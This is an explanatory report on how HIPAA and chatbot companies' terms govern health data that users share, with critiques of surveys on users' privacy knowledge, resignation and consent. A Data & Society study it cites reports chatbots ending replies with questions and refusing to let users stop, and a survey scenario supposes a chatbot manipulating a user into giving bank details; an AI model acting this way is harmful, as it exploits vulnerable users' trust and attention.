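Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the information and in what role. The law binds providers, insurers, clearinghouses that process medical claims, and their contractors, which it calls business associates. These organisations must protect the information and notify patients of certain breaches. HIPAA doesn't restrict what a patient does with her own copy, and it doesn't cover that copy once she gives it to a company working for her.

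| Where the ALT result is | Does HIPAA apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's records system | Yes | The hospital is a health care provider |
| A contractor storing records for the hospital | Yes | The contractor is a business associate |
| ChatGPT for Healthcare, used by the hospital under a HIPAA agreement | Yes | OpenAI is working for the hospital |
| A PDF on the patient's phone | No | The patient holds her own copy |
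| An ordinary ChatGPT conversation | Usually no | OpenAI is serving a consumer |
| ChatGPT's health feature for consumers | Usually no | OpenAI is serving a consumer and offers no business associate agreement |

So the same model could process the same number under two sets of rules, depending on whether the doctor or the patient entered it. King and colleagues found a similar divide over training, with the developers generally excluding business customers' data by default.

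Geoghegan says in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that sharing medical records with the feature would remove their HIPAA protection. This is true of the copy that OpenAI receives, but the hospital's own copy remains protected. She also warned in January that OpenAI could change its terms at any time, and ten months later it changed its terms on training.

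Health information protected by HIPAA can still be exposed. Hospitals often depend on outdated software and many outside vendors, and health care data breaches have become more common, according to CyberScoop's *Your AI doctor doesn't have to follow the same privacy rules*. A large technology company may well have better security than a small clinic. But the clinic has legal duties under HIPAA if something goes wrong, whereas the chatbot company's duties come mainly from its own promises and a patchwork of state and consumer protection law.

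### Rival products and health apps

Anthropic describes Claude for Healthcare as built on "HIPAA-ready infrastructure". CyberScoop notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that its health product follows HIPAA, and the lawyers it interviewed doubted that phrases such as "HIPAA-ready" amount to much more than a promise to be careful. A business associate agreement gives a hospital using such a product firmer protection than the phrase does.

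HIPAA would not usually cover the records that a user connects to Microsoft's Copilot Health either, since Microsoft collects them at the user's request. Microsoft's policy on removing personal details was the strictest of the six in 2025, but it applied to Copilot in general and predates Copilot Health.

People cannot reliably tell which privacy rules apply to a service from the company that owns it. Amazon, for example, owns One Medical, a chain of primary care clinics that must protect patients' lab results under HIPAA. If a patient pasted the same result into Amazon's Nova chatbot, a general consumer product, HIPAA would usually not protect that copy.

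Apps built specifically for health do not necessarily handle privacy more carefully. Yener, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can I Trust This Chatbot?*, chose 12 health chatbots, including symptom checkers and therapy bots, from the top search results in Apple's and Google's US app stores. They created test accounts and reviewed each app's sign-up disclosures, privacy controls and privacy policy. Six apps did not present a privacy policy during sign-up, and only two let users turn off data sharing at that point. Most of the policies did not cover how the company protected data.

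The sample is small, and an app with 5,000 downloads counts the same as one with more than 10 million. When two researchers tested the 59-item checklist, their agreement was 0.66, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They then divided up the remaining apps, so no second person checked most of the results. The count of missing privacy policies is probably more reliable than the judgements about whether a policy is adequate, because it takes less interpretation.

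### An answer key

As of early December 2026, these statements are true of ordinary consumer accounts in the United States:

- HIPAA usually does not apply to health information that a person types into a general-purpose chatbot, uploads to it or connects to it.
- A hospital must still protect its own copy of a test result after the patient has shared hers.
- ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek all use consumer chats for model training by default.
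- The companies behind these five chatbots allow people to read some conversations.
- Deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it.
- OpenAI normally erases a deleted ChatGPT conversation within 30 days, but it can keep some for security or legal reasons, or if it has already de-identified them.
- OpenAI does not train its foundation models on medical records synced to ChatGPT's health feature, but it may train on conversations about them unless the user has turned that off.
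- Disconnecting a medical record from ChatGPT does not delete earlier conversations that used it.
- A promise not to sell data still allows a company to share it with contractors.
- A company can change its terms after a user has shared her information.

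## Measuring what users know about data use

The woman with the raised ALT might feel well informed about her chatbot because she once skimmed its privacy policy, yet still believe that deleting a conversation makes the model forget her lab report. A survey that asks only how informed people feel would count her as informed. To measure what people know about data practices, researchers have to ask factual questions and mark the answers.

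How well people think they understand privacy law can differ widely from how well they do. ClearDATA's *Many Americans Don't Realize Digital Health Apps Could Be Selling Their Personal Data* reports a Harris Poll of more than 2,000 US adults. Of those polled, 68% called themselves very or somewhat familiar with HIPAA, yet 81% assumed that it protects all the health data digital health apps collect. If both figures describe the whole sample, at least 49% of respondents felt familiar with the law but were wrong about what it covers. ClearDATA paid for the poll and sells security services to health care organisations, so it has an interest in alarming results.

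A good test also lets people answer "don't know". People who are unsure whether HIPAA covers a chatbot may check before uploading anything, but those who are sure it does have no reason to. A forced-choice question groups unsure people with misinformed ones and credits some lucky guesses. The answer key also has to be updated when companies change their terms, as OpenAI's change in November made some previously correct answers about training on health conversations wrong.

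### The Annenberg quiz

The fullest test of Americans' knowledge of data use is *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023), published through the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication. In August and September 2022, less than three months before ChatGPT came out, the researchers gave a nationally representative sample of 2,014 adult internet users 17 statements about business practices and the law, to be answered true, false or don't know. They took from medical ethics the idea that consent requires both understanding and freedom to refuse, and used the quiz to test understanding. Facebook paid for the survey with an unrestricted grant.

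The table shows the statements that bear most closely on health information and chatbots.

| Statement | True (%) | False (%) | Don't know (%) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A website can collect information about my behaviour even if I don't register | 71 | 5 | 24 | True |
| If a website has a privacy policy, it won't share my information without my permission | 33 | 44 | 23 | False |
| The federal government requires companies to get users' opt-in before tracking them | 24 | 30 | 45 | False |
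| The federal government regulates the types of digital information companies collect about people | 30 | 24 | 45 | False |
| HIPAA prevents apps that provide health information from selling user data to marketers | 37 | 18 | 45 | False |
| Some social media platforms listen to conversations through users' phones to sell them ads | 44 | 16 | 40 | False |

Turow and colleagues graded the quiz like a school test. They gave an F to the 77% of respondents who got nine or fewer answers right, including the 6% who got none right. Another 15% got a D, and only one person got an A. Scores rose with income and education and peaked among people aged 35 to 44, but every group's average was below 50%.

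The grading is strict enough that someone who flipped a coin for every statement would average 8.5 right answers and fail about 69% of the time. It also counts "don't know" as a wrong answer. People admitted not knowing more often than they gave a wrong answer. Averaged over the 17 statements, about 37% of answers were right, 22% were wrong and 41% were "don't know", so people who gave a definite answer were right nearly two-thirds of the time.

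The HIPAA statement is an exception, because people who gave an answer were wrong twice as often as right. In total, 37% believed that HIPAA stops apps from selling their data, and 45% said they didn't know. The usual summary exaggerates the error by combining the two groups. For example, infoDOCKET (2023), a library news site, carried the claim that more than eight in ten Americans "believe, incorrectly" that HIPAA does this. A plain notice on the upload screen might be enough to inform many of those who said they didn't know.

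More people also chose the wrong answer than the right one on three other statements. Those who answered wrongly thought that federal rules limit what companies collect, that US law makes platforms liable for illegal content their users post, and that social media platforms listen through phones. The first two mistakes, like the HIPAA one, overstate how much the law protects people. They lower p, the probability of harm in the privacy calculus, which makes a person more willing to share. The belief about phones raises p. Someone who holds both kinds of false belief could, by accident, judge the overall risk roughly correctly while being wrong about its source.

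Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018), in *Persistent Misperceptions*, had already found that people take the phrase "privacy policy" as a promise that the company will protect their privacy. A chatbot user who sees a link with that label may therefore feel reassured without clicking it.

Nobody seems to have repeated the quiz since chatbots became popular. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two national surveys from this year, but they focused on attitudes. AARP, an American organisation for older people, has more relevant findings. It found that 57% of older adults were unsure who would have access to health information entered into a generative AI tool, and that 34% believed regulations would protect anything they entered into a tool that called itself "HIPAA compliant". A tool's claim to be compliant does not make HIPAA apply to it, so the phrase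 could mislead about a third of this group.

Unless the 2022 survey is repeated, its results are a baseline for what people know about the commercial internet in general. Someone who thinks HIPAA covers a fertility app may or may not think it covers ChatGPT. In the journal version, *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow and colleagues predict that people who have trouble understanding today's tracking are unlikely to understand the data collection behind machine learning.

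### What UK chatbot users expected

In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025) tested part of that prediction with 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly. They did not tell participants beforehand that the study was about privacy. Each participant saw the settings screen of an invented chatbot, ConvoGenie, modelled on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and then chose what they thought its switches would do.

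When asked what happens when a user turns off training, 54% of respondents correctly answered that the company stops using the user's data in future but the model keeps what it has already learned. Another 36% thought opting out would also remove what the model had already learned, and 10% expected the company to keep using the user's data regardless.

Deletion confused people more. When asked about a user who deletes all her chats, 43% expected the model to lose what it had learned from them immediately or within days, and only 47% correctly answered "never". For deleting the whole account, both figures were 46%. More than three-quarters expected the company to erase deleted chats permanently at once, although OpenAI, for example, may take up to 30 days. Clearing chat history was also the most common precaution, taken by 31%, and some of them presumably thought it removed what the model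 had learned from their chats.

Unlike the Annenberg quiz, these questions had no "don't know" option, so the 36% and 43% probably include people who were guessing. On the other hand, the researchers defined model training at the start of the survey because some people in the pilot had never heard of it, and ordinary users without that definition might do worse. The sample was also well educated, with about 70% holding a degree, and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

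Only 61 of the 211 participants (28.9%) said they had known that users can opt out of training, and 15 (7.1%) had done so. Some participants probably said they had known because they saw the feature named in a list, so true awareness may be lower.

Malki and colleagues write that three-quarters of those who knew about the opt-out had not used it, but they give the fraction as 41 of 61, which is 67%. The 41 can't be right, because it would mean that 20 of those participants had opted out, and only 15 people in the whole study did. It is probably a misprint. If all 15 knew about the opt-out, 46 of the 61 had not used it, which matches the reported three-quarters. The number would be higher than 46 if anyone who opted out did not report knowing about the feature.

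### Borrowing the therapist's rules

*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) helps explain where false beliefs come from. In August and September 2024, the researchers interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Seven assumed that HIPAA or similar rules protected these conversations, and 17 had only a vague idea of how a company might store or use them.

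The seven had reasons that seemed sensible to them. One woman had always signed confidentiality papers with her therapists, and assumed that the terms she had clicked to accept for the chatbot included an equivalent. One man reasoned that a chatbot with a database of research should also have the relevant laws and procedures, but having information about HIPAA doesn't mean that a chatbot's owner must comply with it. A third participant thought that health information is equally sensitive whoever receives it, and expected the same law to apply. That is a reasonable view of what the law ought to be, but whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the information.

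Some of the vague notions were partly right. One participant thought that "everything just goes into a big database" and that the system was constantly learning. The database part is roughly true of ordinary chats, but companies train models in separate runs, so a model doesn't usually learn from each message as it arrives. Another participant, who had worked on training AI, correctly expected companies to use conversations to refine their models. She was also sure that they anonymised the data first, but that depends on the company.

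Interviews with 21 people show what kinds of mistakes people make, but they are a poor guide to how common those mistakes are. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of users, a result of seven (33%) would be compatible with a true share from about 17% to 55%. The similarity between that 33% and the 37% in the Annenberg quiz may be a coincidence.

### A 2026 survey of feeling informed

*From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026), the most recent survey of American users, measured how informed they feel but did not test what they know. It asked 267 chatbot users to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement averaged 2.30 for feeling well informed about a chatbot's data practices before starting to use it, 2.38 for reviewing its privacy policy or terms, and 1.98 for being confident that chatbots handle personal data securely and responsibly.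 70% said they hesitated to share medical information.

Men felt better informed than women, and people who used chatbots several times a day felt better informed than people who used them less. The survey can't show whether either group was in fact better informed. Frequent users may have learned more about the settings, or they may just have grown comfortable with the product.

Gumusel and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn, X and Reddit and then through friends and colleagues, so their sample differs a good deal from American users in general. About 61% were aged 18 to 34, compared with what they report as 23% of the population. They write that nearly three-quarters had at least a bachelor's degree, but the percentages in their table add up to 84%. Turow and colleagues found that people with more education scored higher on factual questions, so this sample probably knows more than most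 users.

### Familiar practices and alarming ones

In the Annenberg survey, people's general sense of danger apparently had little to do with knowing the facts in the quiz. Overall, 80% of respondents agreed that what companies learn about them online can harm them. The share was also 80% among the 77% who failed the quiz, so it must have been about the same among those who passed.

Malki and colleagues gave participants ten short scenarios about particular dangers and asked, for each one, whether they had ever thought of something like it before, whether it was possible, and how concerned they were.

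| Scenario | Had thought of it before (%) | Quite or very concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The company trains its models on a user's chats | 76 | 9 |
| Information stays in the model after the original is deleted | 52 | 30 |
| A cyberattack puts chats, names and email addresses online | 52 | 63 |
| Authorities use someone's chats as evidence | 46 | 29 |
| The company's staff read a user's chats | 40 | 25 |
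| Advertisers buy insights from a user's health chats | 39 | 52 |
| A skilled user makes the chatbot reveal other people's data | 27 | 42 |
| A browser extension leaks a user's prompts | 25 | 45 |
| A chatbot manipulates a user into sharing bank details | 21 | 52 |
| Credit agencies buy predictions based on budgeting chats | 20 | 59 |

Training was the most familiar scenario and the least worrying; 74% were not at all or only a little concerned about it. Few people had thought about the credit scenario, but most worried about it once they read it. Across all ten scenarios, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.65.

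The evidence that familiarity makes people calm is weak. Without the training scenario, the correlation shrinks to about −0.33, which could easily be chance with only nine scenarios left. The scenarios also differ in how much harm they describe. A damaged credit score costs money, whereas someone whose chats help to train a model may never notice. Half the participants had already thought of a cyberattack, yet it worried more of them than any other scenario, which severity explains better than novelty. Under the privacy calculus, people can regard training as nearly certain and still see little risk in it if they think the harm is tiny.

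Participants may have been right to rank cyberattacks above training as a concern, since a breach of a stored lab report is more likely to cause harm than training on it. They seem to have judged human review less well. All five large chatbot providers that Christakis compared reserve the right to let people read conversations, yet only 40% of the UK participants had thought of this, and only a quarter were quite or very concerned once they had.

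People can also think about training without understanding it. Malki and colleagues suspect that many participants took it to mean general improvement of the app, as when a company studies which buttons people press. The results on deletion support this. When asked what deleting their chats would do, fewer than half of participants answered that learned patterns would stay in the model permanently. A few minutes later, 98% said that a scenario in which deleted information remains in a model was possible. Most participants could accept this once they read about it, but many had not used it to answer the earlier question.

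The survey can't settle how these users would feel if they knew more. It measured their concern seconds after they read each scenario, and some of that alarm might fade by the following week. Several scenarios also described a victim. A participant who had never thought about health advertising before reading about a sick user whose chats led to ads for remedies was reacting to both the practice and the story.

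### Ignorance, indifference or resignation

Most people in the UK study had left training switched on. They may not have known they could turn it off, may not have minded, or may have thought it pointless to do so. Each explanation implies a different remedy, and the numbers allow a rough estimate of how much each accounts for.

Of the 196 participants who had not opted out of training, about 150 had not known that they could. Only a quarter of the 61 who did know had opted out. If everyone else had learned of the setting and behaved the same way, the share opting out would have risen from 7% to about 25%. That estimate may be too high, since people who care about privacy are more likely to have looked for the setting.

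The simplest explanation for the 46 who knew and did nothing is that they were indifferent to training, which worried the sample as a whole little. That indifference was narrow, since most of the same participants worried about advertisers learning from health chats. In the Annenberg survey, only 18% of Americans agreed that they don't care what companies learn about them online. The indifference may also rest on a mistaken belief that opting out removes what the model has already learned, in which case users would see no harm in waiting. If they knew that opting out affects only future training, they would have a reason to do it before uploading a blood test.

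Turow and colleagues call people resigned if they agree that they want control over what marketers can learn about them online and that they have come to believe they have little. By that definition, 74% of Americans are resigned. But agreeing with both statements doesn't show that resignation is why people share. When offered a discount at a supermarket they used in return for personal information, 47% of respondents accepted. Of those, 81% were resigned and 50% accepted the idea of trading data for benefits, and the researchers conclude that resignation is a much more likely motive.

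The published percentages imply that about 68% of people who refused the supermarket's offer were also resigned, and that roughly 51% of resigned people accepted it, compared with 34% of everyone else. That difference is real, but much smaller than the one between 81% and 50%. Because 81% and 50% add up to more than 100%, at least 31% of the people who accepted were both resigned and in favour of trade-offs.

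Resignation and knowledge were unrelated in the Annenberg survey. About 74% of those who failed the quiz were resigned, compared with about 77% of those who passed. Teaching people more facts about tracking might therefore leave them feeling just as powerless. Some of the better informed may be right that they have little control over marketers.

Chatbot users have expressed less resignation, at least about particular settings. Only 10% of the UK participants expected the company to keep using their data after they opted out, and 14 of the 151 who gave usable answers to open questions expressed cynicism or distrust. For some, distrust was a reason to be more careful. Eleven of Kwesi's interviewees took no precautions. Five of them thought precautions were pointless, and one said, "I can't stop it anyway." Seven accepted that sharing might harm them but cared more about feeling better now,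 and five hoped their conversations would help improve the technology for other people. Some gave more than one reason.

The seven interviewees who put immediate relief first come close to describing the privacy calculus in their own words. One interviewee said that the benefits outweighed the risks. But the same interviews contain many mistakes about the law and data storage.

A combination of ignorance and narrow indifference best fits the evidence on training. On medical confidentiality, ignorance fits better than indifference or resignation, because someone who believes that HIPAA protects her conversation cannot yet be indifferent or resigned to a lack of protection. Resignation is common among Americans, but the evidence that it drives what people tell chatbots comes mainly from a few interviews.

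An experiment could better separate ignorance, indifference and resignation. Researchers could tell a random half of a chatbot's users that HIPAA doesn't apply and that opting out works only for future chats, and show them where to opt out. If ignorance is the main cause, those users should share less or opt out more than the rest. Indifferent users would change nothing, and neither would resigned users unless the researchers first convinced them that opting out works.

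## Checking whether the choice to share is informed, free and reversible

When the woman with the raised ALT signed up for her chatbot, she accepted the company's terms. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd has called consent "moral magic" because it can turn a trespass into a dinner party. A user's consent can likewise permit a company to use her lab report in ways that would otherwise be wrong or illegal. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) takes up Hurd's phrase and argues that most consent to data use is a fiction and should have much less power.

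Solove calls consent meaningful if the person is informed, free from coercion and undue manipulation, and able to judge the risk. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, consent also isn't free if the person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment. These conditions suggest four tests for a health disclosure. The privacy calculus can predict what people share even if their disclosures fail all four tests, but a disclosure is an informed trade-off only if it passes them all.

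| Test | Why consent needs it | Why an informed trade-off needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | A person who is wrong about a practice has not agreed to it | The risk she weighs has to be roughly the real one |
| Foreseeable consequences | Her agreement can't extend to uses she had no way of imagining | There has to be a risk she can estimate |
| A real alternative | She must be able to refuse without serious loss | She has to be comparing sharing with something else she could do |
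| Ability to withdraw | Her agreement should end when she changes her mind | The cost of a mistake depends on whether she can undo it |

### Accurate beliefs

In this invented example with arbitrary units, a woman expects a benefit of 50 from uploading her test results. She will lose 1,000 if someone uses them against her. She believes the chance of that is 2%, which makes the expected harm 20, so she uploads them. The chance is really 8% and the expected harm 80, so on average uploading leaves her 30 worse off.

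If the answer were worth 200 to her, perhaps because she had been in pain for weeks, knowing the true risk would not change her decision, since 200 is more than either 20 or 80. Her neighbour makes the opposite mistake, thinking the risk is 8% when it is 2%. She keeps her results to herself and gives up help that would have left her 30 better off on average.

| Benefit | Risk she believes | True risk | What she does | What she would do if she knew |
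|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 8% | Shares | Not share |
| 200 | 2% | 8% | Shares | Share |
| 50 | 8% | 2% | Does not share | Share |

A false belief about risk changes the decision to share only if the break-even risk (the benefit divided by the loss) lies between the believed risk and the true risk. If the loss is 1,000, the break-even risk is 5% for a benefit of 50 and 20% for a benefit of 200. Someone with a lot to gain may be badly misinformed and still make the choice she would have made if well informed. So although most Americans failed a quiz on data practices in 2022, their scores can't show how many share things they wouldn't share if they knew the facts.

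Even then, the false belief can leave her worse off. Suppose she could halve the risk by removing her name and her clinic from the report, and she counts the trouble of doing so as a loss of 15. If she thinks the risk is 2%, halving it reduces her expected loss by only 10, so she leaves them in. At the true risk, halving it would reduce her expected loss by 40. Had she known this, she would still have shared the report, but without her name and clinic.

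She is unlikely to learn this from experience. If the risk is 8%, 92 of every 100 women who upload their results come to no harm, and they could easily conclude that an estimate of 2% was about right. Some of the other eight may never connect the harm with the upload, since people who are turned down for a job seldom learn why.

Reading a privacy notice may not correct a user's mistaken beliefs about how her data is protected. Solove cites a study by Kirsten Martin in which people read a notice and still believed that it protected their data more than it did. In another study, Omri Ben-Shahar and his team simplified a notice in several ways and found essentially no effect on how well people understood it. Neither study involved a chatbot, but a chatbot company has at least as much to explain in its notice.

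### Foreseeable consequences

The invented example included a true risk of 8%. For a real conversation with a chatbot, nobody could supply that number.

In his 2013 article *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove calls the usual legal approach "privacy self-management". It gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each disclosure. One of his main objections is that many privacy harms arise when organisations combine data they collected at different times. People decide about each piece of data separately, and usually don't know what it will be combined with.

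Suppose that over a year the woman with the raised ALT asks her chatbot to explain her liver enzymes, suggest a wine to go with lamb, draft an email about a missed Monday shift, and tell her whether car insurers ask about old driving offences. Each request is ordinary, but together they suggest a drinking problem, which she may not have.

Adding up the harm of each request separately can likewise understate the total. Suppose each answer is worth 5 to her and each request, taken alone, carries an expected harm of 1. Four requests then appear to bring a benefit of 20 for a harm of 4. If the four together carry an expected harm of 40, she ends up worse off by 20, even though she judged each request correctly. In *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*, Acquisti (2004) makes the general point that the risk of revealing several pieces of information is greater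 than the sum of the separate risks. He compares this to young smokers, who understand the long-term danger of smoking but not how the small risk of each cigarette builds up to it.

Each detail shrinks the group of people a record could belong to. In an invented example, a city has 1,000 women aged 45, of whom 100 take a statin, and five of those had blood taken at a particular clinic last week. No single fact identifies any of those five women, but the three together nearly do.

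What companies will infer is even harder to foresee, because they analyse data to find things that aren't obvious. What a woman's messages reveal about her depends partly on patterns in other people's messages, which she will never see. Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, calls his own privacy decisions "a wild guess" and writes that he doesn't know enough to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell. He would want to question the company's engineers, read its contracts with other firms and examine its security, but he wouldn't have time to do this for every company he deals with.

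Some of the risks are easier to estimate than others. Acquisti distinguishes events with a usable track record, such as credit card fraud, from events like identity theft five years from now, where conditions change too fast for the past to be much of a guide. Other risks, such as whether someone will break today's encryption, are almost wholly a matter of opinion. Health conversations involve all three. A researcher could perhaps estimate how often companies of a certain size suffer breaches, but whether a future owner of a chatbot company will sell health profiles to insurers is closer to a matter of opinion.

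### Present bias and the feeling of control

Better information would help with false beliefs and some unforeseeable risks, but Acquisti argues it would not be enough. People also have trouble processing what they know and may act against their better judgement. His main example is present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever happens now.

In a simple version, a person halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. Suppose the woman with a benefit of 50 and a true expected harm of 80 knows both numbers. If someone asks her on Monday whether she would want to upload her results next Friday, both the benefit and the harm lie in the future, so she compares 25 with 40 and says no. On Friday evening the answer is seconds away but the harm is still in the future, so she compares the full 50 with 40 and uploads her results. She regrets it by Monday, although she was never misinformed.

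Acquisti's paper is a theoretical argument, and an experiment in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) challenges it. Cofone starts from the idea that tempted people and uncertain people should want different things. Someone who knows she will be tempted into sharing on Friday would want to commit on Monday to not sharing, as dieters do when they keep no junk food at home. Someone who doesn't know how risky the disclosure is would want to put off deciding until she learns more.

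Cofone offered 357 Americans a $7 Starbucks voucher if a promotional website published their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if it did not. They could choose at once or wait a week for details of the website. Waiting cost one group a dollar, while choosing at once cost another group a dollar.

| Group | Private voucher at once | Public voucher at once | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge for either | 25% | 53% | 22% |
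| Waiting costs $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Choosing at once costs $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone reports that 14% of participants paid to wait and 10% paid to lock in their privacy. A large share switched to choosing later when choosing immediately became more expensive. Cofone concludes that people who value privacy give it up more because of uncertainty than temptation.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The 14% and the 10% are 17 people and 12 people, a difference that chance could easily produce. The move to "later" could mean only that people will answer an email to gain a dollar. Another 29% gave up a dollar to take the public voucher at once. That choice neither locks in privacy nor keeps options open, so many participants evidently just wanted to be finished. The experiment also gave people little temptation, because every voucher arrived about a week after the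 second decision point, whatever they chose. Cofone notes that the information was not sensitive and that the results don't rule out people being tempted to use an app that then collects their data. A frightened patient deciding whether to share a lab report with a chatbot is much closer to that situation than to choosing a coffee voucher.

*Misplaced Confidences*, by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, examines what happens when people feel in control of their information. It distinguishes control over releasing information from control over what others do with it afterwards. Privacy settings mostly offer control over release, but the harm comes from later use.

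In their first experiment, 132 students answered questions for profiles on a planned campus website. Half the students were told that their profile would certainly be published, and the others that the researchers would publish a randomly chosen half of the profiles. The second group faced half the risk of exposure but answered only 61.5% of the most intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. The researchers attributed this to the loss of control. Random selection also halves the expected benefit of having a profile, but the two groups wrote equally long answers to the open questions, which suggests that they were about equally motivated.

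Another of the experiments is closer to a chatbot's settings page. The researchers asked 134 students about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. They told some students that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. Others could allow publication by ticking a box that was off by default. Students with the box allowed the researchers to publish more of their sensitive answers, and those with a separate box for each question allowed the most. In one group the researchers also asked to publish gender, age and country of birth, and every student agreed, although these details make people much easier to identify.

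The students were answering a campus survey and had little reason to expect harm. Brandimarte and colleagues also accept that no objective standard shows whether anyone revealed too much. They base their argument on the pattern of responses, in which people reacted to features that didn't affect the risk and ignored some that did. If chatbot users behave similarly, an opt-out switch or a permission screen could reassure the woman with the raised ALT more than it protects her, and she might type things she would otherwise leave out.

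### A real alternative

A person who can't afford a doctor may fully understand the risks of a chatbot and use it anyway. In KFF's March poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health in the past year said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said it was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Some people gave both reasons, so the share who gave at least one is between 19% and 37%.

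| AI health users | Could not afford a provider | No regular provider or no appointment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 18% |
| Under 30 | 29% | 38% |
| 50 and over | 12% | 6% |
| Household income under $40,000 | 32% | About 25% |

The poll also found that 30% of uninsured adults had turned to AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. But poor people don't account for most of the use. In KFF's May 2026 survey, about three in ten adults at every income level used AI for health at least monthly. People at different income levels differ more in why they use it than in how often. Most people who ask a chatbot about their health probably could see a doctor but prefer a quick answer, while a sizeable minority, and many young people, don't really have that option.

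A person without a doctor may still have an alternative to sharing. The woman with the raised ALT could ask the chatbot a general question without mentioning her drinking, but she would get a worse answer. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 Americans diagnosed with depression while they tried a chatbot called Zenny. The participants wanted advice that fitted their own lives but held back the sensitive details the chatbot needed to give it. One had a therapist she liked but could see only once a month, so vague advice from a chatbot was a poor substitute.

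A lack of alternatives does not by itself invalidate consent. A patient with one treatable tumour and one available operation has no good alternative, but her consent to surgery is still valid. Consent is less clearly free when help is offered only on condition that the person agrees to something the help doesn't require. Solove points out that HIPAA restricts hospitals from making care conditional on patients agreeing to let their data be used for marketing. The GDPR's rule is broader, and regulators presume that consent isn't free if a company makes a service conditional on data uses that the service doesn't need.

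Some chatbot terms meet that standard better than others. A ChatGPT user can turn off model training and still get her lab results explained, so she has a real choice about training if she knows the setting exists. A Gemini user who turns off the equivalent setting generally loses her past conversations, which is a modest detriment. No setting lets a user have the conversation without the company receiving it.

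### Drift and resignation

Often there is no moment when a person decides to share, though the four tests assume there is one. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a six-month study from the research institute Data & Society of 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for their emotional wellbeing. The researchers interviewed all 18, and some participants also kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or gave a second interview.

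Most participants had started with ordinary tasks such as schoolwork or planning. They moved on to asking for relationship advice, then to venting and coping with distress, and in time some described traumas and diagnoses. The paper calls this "relational drift". One participant could not remember how it had begun, and noticed it only when she wondered why a conversation had upset her so much. She had presumably accepted the terms when she was using the chatbot to get work done, and nothing prompted her to reconsider them when her use changed.

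Cost and access were behind much of this. One participant couldn't afford $200 for therapy or the reduced rate an online therapy company offered her. Others had lost their therapist when they moved or changed jobs. The chatbots' design may also have contributed. Several participants complained that the chatbot ended its replies with questions and kept talking when they tried to stop, and one said it "won't let you have the last word".

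Participants who knew more about data practices were not reliably more worried or more careful. Some did take precautions, such as using temporary chats or choosing Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's privacy promises at the time, but they could use only the tools the companies provided. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that users have a "deficit of options" more than a deficit of information, and that disclosure rules therefore do not address the problem.

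A study of eighteen people can't show that knowledge makes no difference in general, and people who volunteer to discuss their chatbot use for months are probably more reflective than most. The researchers also say they began with the view that current AI governance is inadequate. Their study is more convincing on how people come to share intimate information, because several participants described the process independently and in detail.

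One participant reasoned like someone who has stopped trying to refuse. If companies were going to use her data anyway, she said, "let me use it for my advantage". Nora Draper and Joseph Turow call this digital resignation. They describe it as an understandable response to how companies collect data, and say that companies' own practices encourage it.

Resignation fits the privacy calculus, because a person's decision should depend on the harm that sharing adds. Suppose a woman puts the expected harm at 80 if she shares and 75 if she doesn't, because she assumes that the company or some data broker already has the information. Sharing then adds only 5, so a benefit of 50 easily outweighs it. A researcher would record that she saw a large risk and shared anyway, and might conclude that she had accepted the risk when she only believed she couldn't avoid it.

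Whether she is right depends on the data. A broker may well know her address and shopping habits whatever she does. But the chatbot company probably won't know about her evening drinking or her ALT level unless she types them in. Resigned users may therefore be most willing to give up the information they could still protect. If so, their resignation is partly a false belief, and it belongs under the first test as well as the third.

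### The ability to withdraw

Sharing under uncertainty is more reasonable when the decision can be reversed. The woman in the earlier example has a benefit of 50, a possible loss of 1,000 and an 8% risk, which we can assume is spread evenly over four years, at 2% a year. If she can delete the results completely after one year, her expected harm is 20, which is less than the benefit, so uploading them is worthwhile. If she can't, her expected harm is 80 and she should keep them to herself.

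Cofone similarly argues that if people share because they can't yet know the risk, the law should let them revisit the decision when they learn more. This is a new argument for the right to be forgotten, which lets people require an organisation to erase data about them. It doesn't depend much on the voucher experiment, because being able to reverse a decision also helps people who share out of temptation, such as the woman who uploads her results on Friday and regrets it on Monday.

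Chatbot users can take back only part of what they shared. Deleting a conversation usually removes the stored copy, but not what a model has learned from it or what the company has passed to others. Acquisti observed that people who release information to online shops lose control of it for an unpredictable time, and the same applies to chatbots.

Sharing health information gradually makes it harder to withdraw. Someone who uploaded a single report knows what to delete, but someone who has mentioned her drinking, her marriage and her panic attacks in passing over eight months would have to search hundreds of conversations about other things, as well as the chatbot's saved memories. She could delete everything, but she would lose whatever made the chatbot useful to her. For people like the participants in the Data & Society study, some of whom had no other regular source of support, that is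 a serious detriment.

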